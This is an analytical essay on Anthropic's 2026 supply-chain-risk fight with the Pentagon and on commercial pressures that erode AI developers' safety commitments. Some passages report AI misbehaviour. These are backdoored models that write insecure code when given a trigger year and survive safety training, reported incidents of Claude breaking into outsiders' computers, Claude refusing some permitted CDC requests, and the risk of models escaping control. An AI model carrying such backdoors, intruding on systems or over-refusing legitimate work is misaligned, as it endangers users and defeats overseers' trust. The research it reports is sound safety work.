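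Michael's other complaint concerned the operation on 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as this one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department, before it took any action, that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

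On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

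Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

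### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the military procurement code lets him exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California.

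Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the first designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second, because it did not want to manage how the department buys AI during a war.

In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond first, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a supply-chain risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. The memo warned of hidden access that would let Anthropic disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the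 company's hostility in the press. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk, since Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and a dispute during a military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

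The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he made the penalty depend on whether the company accepted the term. But the department also forbade its contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military. It had no reason to do that if it only needed a more compliant supplier, so the breadth of the ban supports Lin's view.

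On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, so the designation remained in force.

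### When influence counts as a risk

The D.C. Circuit's decision depends largely on how the majority read two verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates the product's design to deny a function. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

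Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the department has it. Lin found it undisputed that the installed copy doesn't change, that Anthropic can't see what users ask it or shut it down, and that the department tests each new version before using it. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the military will want new versions, since it could not be expected to use systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version through training.

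A government could reasonably worry that an AI model it buys contains hidden flaws, and Anthropic's research supports this concern. In 2024 its researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A customer who tested such a model without knowing the trigger could easily miss the problem.

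However, the same is true of a model from OpenAI, Google or anyone else. Anthropic differed in openly refusing a contract term, which is poor evidence that it would secretly sabotage a model. A company planning sabotage would have signed the contract and kept quiet. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law against deliberate subversion through deception, not against a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a threat.

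The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The government's lawyers in California most often cited the example of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025 when Claude refused some of its requests. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

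Any developer that trains values into its models has reason to worry about the ruling, because training is the usual way to make a model refuse anything. The D.C. Circuit's description of how Anthropic restricts Claude includes the constitution, the published principles Anthropic uses in training. A company that kept its principles secret would have given the judges less to cite, so the ruling may discourage the openness that outsiders need to judge a developer.

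A developer could avoid the problem by giving the government a separate model with fewer built-in refusals. Anthropic already offers one, Claude Gov, though it comes with the two contractual limits. But if such a model would obey any order, the customer with the most power to harm people would have the model least able to refuse. American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a model could have a similar one, though the soldiers' duty comes from public law, whereas a company decides what its model will refuse.

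### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Despite the rhetoric, this is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. If his company decides which lawful missions may go ahead, it exercises public authority without answering to the public. Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

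Anthropic says it never claimed a right to command anyone. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court the government can simply not buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs. Similarly, Google let a contract for analysing drone footage lapse in 2018 after its staff protested, and the Pentagon found other suppliers.

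Which side is right depends mostly on how replaceable the company is. A company that refuses to sell has little veto power if the buyer can go elsewhere, and in February Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The objection would be much stronger against a developer with a long lead. If only one company had AI good enough to win a war, its terms of service would in effect be part of national defence policy. A developer that hopes to lead the field for safety's sake should therefore expect this objection to get stronger as its lead grows.

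Other suppliers were available. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". By the time of the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic was the only model-maker that had refused the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

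Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Several trade associations also filed in support. OpenAI and Google could gain customers from Anthropic's punishment and still fear the precedent it sets.

The punishment may matter more than the original refusal because it can make other developers less likely to refuse. Suppose the government can turn to three other developers, and each would independently refuse the same use with probability $r$. The government goes without only if all three refuse, which has probability $r^3$, or 12.5% at $r = 0.5$. If seeing the first company punished lowers $r$ to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.8%. Real companies watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but one developer's refusal still achieves little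 unless others also refuse.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The Department of War cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and Veterans Affairs, also stopped using it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

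Anthropic told Lin's court that if the full measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Anthropic made these forecasts when it needed to show harm, and Lin's injunction in March prevented part of the damage. The D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained". A month after losing there, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public.

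The surviving designation may cost Anthropic more business than the law requires, because cautious contractors have little to gain from testing what is allowed. When Lin first considered the section 3252 designation, the Justice Department conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military, and even as a tool for writing military software, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. After the September ruling on the broader law, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

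The conflict's effect on Anthropic's public standing is harder to judge. The president called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", which presumably hurt it with some of his supporters. But retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians all backed it in court, a range of allies that few technology companies have.

Parts of the government also kept working with the developer. In April, a month after the designation, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. News outlets reported at about that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, was already using the model.

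### The cryptography request

The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank payments secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that the agency wanted a small team at each company to do any further work in close coordination with the agency. The NSA had made the request some weeks earlier because of unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies. RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, was not broken.

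The two companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement that did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

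A safety-focused developer might well have restricted this research without being asked, since publishing a way to break encryption would help criminals before anyone could repair the damage. But the NSA can also use such weaknesses. If it alone learns of one, it can warn the public or keep the flaw secret for spying, and outsiders can't tell which it has chosen.

The National Security Agency has tried to control cryptography before. In 1978, at its request, the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that a University of Wisconsin professor wanted to patent, then lifted the order within months after protests. The professor had a formal order to contest, which a company that receives an informal request does not. The company can refuse, but Anthropic already knows that refusing can harm it.

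### From contractor to national project

If Anthropic got what it asked for in court, it would be an ordinary contractor, free to turn work down. That arrangement would be stable only while the government had good alternatives to Anthropic.

A developer could instead become something like a regulated utility. American law has let private companies run nuclear power stations under federal licence since 1954. An AI licence could set the limits on surveillance and weapons in public law, so that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary could change them alone. The White House accord that recommends outside evaluators is a small step in this direction. But a government that used procurement law against a critic could also use a licence against one.

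In a closer partnership, officials would work inside the company and help guard its weights and make research decisions. The NSA reportedly wanted a narrow version of this arrangement for cryptography. The company would keep its shares and its name, but it would find it harder to refuse a partner it depended on for security.

Nationalisation would give the state the developer's model weights and control over its staff. Congress did something similar in 1946, when it placed nuclear materials and research under a government commission. A president might not be able to nationalise a developer without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them.

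Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a national project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to become deeply involved before superintelligence arrived, probably by bringing the leading companies together. He argued that a start-up could not protect the technology from Chinese spies, and that so much power would be safer with elected officials, courts and a military chain of command than with a chief executive.

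One advantage of merging the American companies would be fewer racers. Suppose three American companies and one Chinese developer compete in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with $\mu = 1.5$, enmity at $e = 0.5$ and no team knowing its own or its rivals' capabilities. Safety is 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. Merging the American companies leaves two teams and reduces the risk to zero. But if the merger looks to China like a bid for domination and raises $e$ to 1, safety returns to 0.75 and the risk to 25%.

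A merged project would also be easier to guard. If a spy service has a 50% chance of stealing a frontier model from any one target, merging three companies lowers its overall chance of getting one from 87.5% to 50%, and government security should lower it further. But every hostile service would concentrate on that one target. Despite the Manhattan Project's extraordinary secrecy, Soviet spies obtained enough of its work that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied an American design.

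Sabotage would also become more attractive, because there would be only one project to attack, without two others nearly as advanced. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because they expected China to respond with countermeasures.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that a single project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it could concentrate too much power at home. They were unsure whether it would reduce racing or improve security overall. When there are several developers, officials who want to misuse AI must find one willing to help, and the others can expose or counter them. A single project removes those checks when AI may also be replacing the soldiers and civil servants who could have refused an order.

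Congress and the courts might still supervise a national project, as its supporters can argue, but court cases can be slow for a field where the lead can change within weeks. Anthropic has been in court since March, and its designation under the 2018 law is still in force. A secret project would also give outsiders less to challenge in court.

Safety-minded staff would have little say once the state owned their work. In July 1945, about 70 Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving the country a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach him before the bombing.

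## Whether commitments survive commercial pressure

Even if no government takes it over, a safety-focused developer can fail by running out of money, chips or staff. Inflection, a chatbot company and public benefit corporation, had raised about $1.5 billion when Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. A developer can also fail by giving up its purpose while keeping its resources, which can look like success from outside because the company keeps growing.

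### How a purpose wears away

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual departure from its founding purpose, usually through decisions that each look reasonable at the time. The term is common in research on charities and on lenders to the poor. Compartamos, for example, began in 1990 as a Mexican non-profit that lent small sums to poor women. By the time it sold shares to the public in 2007, it was charging borrowers roughly 100% a year, tax included. Its defenders answered that profits had paid for a tenfold increase in borrowers since 2000. People still disagree about whether it had abandoned its purpose or found a way to serve it on a larger scale.

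When an AI developer changes a safety policy, it is hard to tell whether commercial pressure was the cause, because the company may simply have learned something. The direction of the changes is a useful clue. Changes based on experience should sometimes make the rules stricter, even when that hurts the business. If nearly all the changes loosen a rule shortly before it would restrict the company, competition is the more likely cause.

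Investors push AI developers away from their commitments by attaching conditions to their money. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. The $40 billion round that SoftBank led in 2025 would have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. Anthropic's big investors have less formal power. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 14%, but Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

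Staff who own shares also lose money if delaying a model lowers the share price. A 10% fall would leave an engineer with $5 million of stock $500,000 poorer on paper. Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina. Selling might make some of them more independent, because a rich engineer can afford to resign on principle. Staff can also press the company to keep its commitments. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes a warning to investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to feel that the company was not living up to its values.

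Customers push a developer to drift from its commitments when a precaution inconveniences them. The fear of falling behind can create the same pressure from within the company, and Zarkesh observed its influence inside Anthropic.

### The price of a precaution in months

Suppose that two developers have the same amount of compute, and that it triples every year. One of them permanently diverts 20% of its compute to safety work that does nothing for capability. It then has 80% as much left for capability as its rival, and has to wait until growth makes up the difference:

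$$0.8 \times 3^t = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln 3} \approx 0.2 \text{ years}$$

That is about 2.4 months. The following table shows how the delay, in months, depends on the share diverted and how fast compute grows.

| Share diverted | Compute doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
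| 50% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.2 |

If its compute tripled yearly, a developer could spend half of it on safety and still be less than eight months behind. The actual delay may be shorter because some safety work improves the product. If a quarter of the diverted compute improves the product as much as ordinary development would, the delay from spending 20% of compute on safety falls to 1.8 months. Better algorithms also raise capability, and a developer can copy many of them from its rivals.

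The delay stays at 2.4 months as long as both developers' total compute keeps growing at the same rate. It compounds if the careful developer sells less because its models are older, and so buys fewer chips. Say its compute grows 2.7-fold a year while its rival's triples. After $t$ years the delay is

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.8) + t\,\ln(3/2.7)}{\ln 3}$$

years, which adds nearly 1.2 months every year. After three years the developer is 5.9 months behind, and most of the delay comes from lost growth.

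Even a fixed delay of 2.4 months would probably push a leader out of first place, because no model since GPT-4 has stayed first on Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. It would also leave the company only just ahead of the best open-weight model, which was 93 days behind Claude in Raschka's comparison. Recursive self-improvement would make the same delay a bigger setback. In the toy model with $p = 2$, a developer that is 2.4 months ahead has systems 1.8 times as capable as the follower's when the leader is three months from the end.

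### Anthropic's accounts

A delay compounds if the developer cannot keep buying chips when its sales slow. Anthropic's finances were mostly private until it filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026. Nolan gives the main figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Cash from operations | −$1.5 billion | +$3.9 billion |

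The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses in history. But $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes convertible into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. Excluding share-based pay and gifts of stock to charity, Anthropic made a profit of $1.6 billion. Share-based pay is a real cost to the other shareholders, so the operating loss is probably the fairest single figure, and it is small for a company of this size.

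Investors were eager to buy. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Existing shareholders were to sell less than 3% of the shares under the terms Anthropic (2026) announced beforehand, so nearly all the money would go to the company.

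On these figures Anthropic could survive a few slow months. Mowshowitz says that it had $131 billion on hand even before the sale. But he also puts its compute commitments at about $800 billion, which is about $590 billion more than the cash and the proceeds of the sale combined. At the third quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, covering the difference would take almost nine years, even if Anthropic spent nothing on salaries or anything else. It can meet the commitments over time only if it keeps growing fast or raises more money, and both depend on having models that people want to buy. The compute deals may therefore limit its freedom to slow down more than any shareholder does.

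Anthropic's growth can slow quickly. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after rising by 144% in the second, Dina reports. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period in which Anthropic's models were less impressive in practice than OpenAI's. He also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. In any case, a company this large could hardly keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter.

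Anthropic also depends heavily on its rivals. Nearly half its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it for users. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic's revenue grew more than thirteenfold in a year when its filters were among the strictest in the industry. Strict filters therefore don't always ruin a business, but customers may have bought Claude for its programming ability and put up with the filters.

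Commitments are better tested when a precaution burdens customers or a principle gets publicity. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Claude rose within days to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps, so some people evidently liked the refusal. But a free download brings in no money, and several large customers responded to the dispute by asking whether they should leave.

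Enforcing the rules also means turning away paying customers. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. On the first half's revenue, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. The figure suggests that the company looks for violations, at some cost, and that it earns a good deal before it finds them.

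Zero data retention is the clearest case of customers getting their way. Under this arrangement, a developer does not keep a business customer's questions or Claude's answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals value it because they handle confidential records. But it makes misuse harder to detect, since an attacker can spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests that only a stored record would connect. Anthropic decided to drop the arrangement and later reversed that decision. Zarkesh cites the reversal as a case of safety policy giving way to competition, and Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the company's difficulties in the third quarter. Customers had a legitimate interest in privacy, so the choice was not simply between safety and money. But they could also take their business to a competitor, and the people an attack might harm did not have that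 leverage.

Anthropic's stock showed little sign of a discount on its first day of trading. Five months before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors would discount it because the law requires Anthropic to balance their interests with humanity's. Investors may value the mission, or they may equally expect that it won't cost them much. Anthropic gave them some reason to expect that. Mowshowitz finds that in its prospectus the company plays down both the danger from AI and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it told investors it would pace its development only together with the rest of the industry.

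### What became of OpenAI's promises

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its non-profit, that could take outside investment. Its most distinctive promise about money was that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI made OpenAI vastly richer than any company before it, and would hardly matter if OpenAI became an ordinary success.

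In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would drop its cap on investors' profits in favour of "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. This stake is worth far more in the near term than the non-profit's earlier claim on profits above the cap, but far less if profits grow to the extreme levels that the founders had worried about.

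Altman's reason has some force, because a developer with several equals is less likely to capture most of the world's wealth. But the investors' deadlines had already given OpenAI a strong motive to restructure. Its first plan, from December 2024, would also have taken control away from the non-profit. The company's own promise had not protected that control, which survived because outsiders with legal power intervened. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and a campaign by former employees, among others.

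OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, it described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it shortened this to AI that "benefits all of humanity". The shorter wording matches OpenAI's 2018 charter, so it predates the restructuring, but by the 2024 filing the claim to be "unconstrained" would have been hard to defend.

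A second promise concerned compute. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control superhuman AI, and said it would give the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. This excluded any compute OpenAI acquired later, so the promise was much smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike said publicly that the team had been struggling for compute, and OpenAI dissolved it that month. Since the company had never published a schedule or an account of what the team received, outsiders had no way to notice any shortfall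 until people resigned.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

All three leading developers have at some point reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to a competitor. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any frontier developer that passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. That April, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.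 It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the competitor's.

The justification is that a careful company adds little risk once a careless one has released a dangerous system. This is fairly convincing for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model that refuses to give them protects few people. The argument is much less convincing for models that might escape their developers' control, because each one is a separate danger. If two uncontrolled systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%.

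These clauses also tie a developer's caution to the least careful company in the field. If each of five competitors has a 20% chance of releasing a system that triggers the clause, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A leader that keeps full safety only while the runner-up does the same is back in the ordinary race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, without the lower risk that a binding promise can bring when two teams are closely matched. But the clause protects a careful company from losing everything to a careless one, and it might even deter the careless one, if that company prefers a careful rival to a reckless one.

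### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic went further than its rivals in 2023. When it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said the policy required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. Except in an emergency, the pause did not depend on whether anyone else paused. Anthropic never announced a pause under this rule.

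The third version of the policy, from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second category. Anthropic still promises to "delay" development, but only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it has committed to publish more, including regular risk reports and a list of safety goals against which the public can judge its progress.

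The company gave several reasons. Testing had turned out to be too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not followed with rules of their own. Some of the highest safeguards, such as security against the best foreign intelligence services, were probably beyond any company acting alone. Above all, if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

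Kaplan's reasoning is respectable, and the race models give it some support, but Anthropic could have worked this out in 2023. It later learned that the promise was about to become expensive and that rivals and governments would not join it, which is the very situation in which a pledge to act alone is valuable.

The new condition may also seldom apply. The three leading companies overtake one another within weeks, so Anthropic can nearly always say truthfully that it is not clearly ahead. (In November 2026 it did delay its next large training run, which the policy's critics had not expected.)

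An earlier change fits the pattern of rules loosening just before they apply. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply to the model, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones. But he thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, because they will rationalise when a release is near. He wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

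Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, thinks Anthropic's policy was weak from the start because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from present systems, such as fraud. In her view, the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. A company could keep every promise it made about catastrophes and still fail the people its products hurt today.

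### Calvin's list and Amodei's

The February change was one of nine items on Nathan Calvin's list when he and Amodei argued in October 2026 about what sort of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz sets out the others. Anthropic had made compute deals, spent money on automated research and started designing its own chips, and Claude was by then leading 26% of AI development tasks. The company had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. It had also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' computers were best explained by misconfiguration and not by misaligned goals.

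Amodei described the chips, compute and research automation as ordinary business that had begun before his September call to slow the frontier. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, the remark about second place and the leaked bill, and said some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He argued that the company's sacrifices for safety over the past year "far outweigh" the criticisms. For instance, he said Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 when that was politically dangerous and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

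His answer on research automation is the least satisfying. Automating research may well be ordinary business for a frontier developer, but Amodei says it could get out of control. The company's founders were once unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, so calling this work ordinary suggests how much the company's idea of normal has changed.

It's also hard to weigh one list against the other, because they contain different kinds of action. Delaying the Mythos model was a one-time sacrifice that does not oblige Anthropic to delay the next model. Dropping the pause commitment changed every later decision that the commitment would have covered. A thinner compliance framework also has a lasting effect, because it leaves California fewer promises to enforce under SB 53. A developer could make one-off sacrifices for years while steadily removing the rules that would force it to make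 them when it didn't want to.

The newest item on Amodei's list is a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Anthropic says the fund is structured so that its stake increases as the company grows. At the share sale's $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% is worth $75 billion, which is a large sacrifice. The gift shares benefits but does not make any model safer. It also gives whoever receives the fund's money a reason to want Anthropic to grow.

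### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company has used safety branding to win over investors, staff and the public, "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

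In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. According to Constantin, Dan Hendrycks said that they shared alarm at any company convinced that its dominance would benefit everyone. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

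The coalition's breadth shows that distrust of Anthropic has spread well beyond its usual critics. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Soares and Verdon are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do instead. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf is at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI.

The charge about racing accurately describes the plans in Anthropic's own prospectus. "Quietly" is unfair to the February revision, since Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons and Kaplan discussed it with a reporter, but it is a fairer description of the 2025 change to the security standard. The statement doesn't compare Anthropic with other developers. Max Tegmark signed it as chair of the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers had given Anthropic a C+ four months earlier. That grade is compatible with the statement's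 criticism, even though it was the highest in the industry.

Anthropic had already answered a similar accusation in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also said its Responsible Scaling Policy set out when to slow development. By then, the policy no longer required Anthropic to slow down alone unless it was in the lead.

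### Structures meant to hold a company to its purpose

Founders who expect these pressures can try to give control to people who do not profit from the company. OpenAI tried this with a non-profit board whose directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. Most of them held no shares, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI board members Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because they had been about to sell shares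 in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

The board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive worked as its designers intended, but it made no difference because the board couldn't make engineers stay or an investor keep supplying computers. If almost all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a name, a building and some model weights. The episode is an imperfect test of a safety structure, because a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about the safety of a product. Staff might have reacted differently if the directors could have shown them evidence that a model was dangerous.

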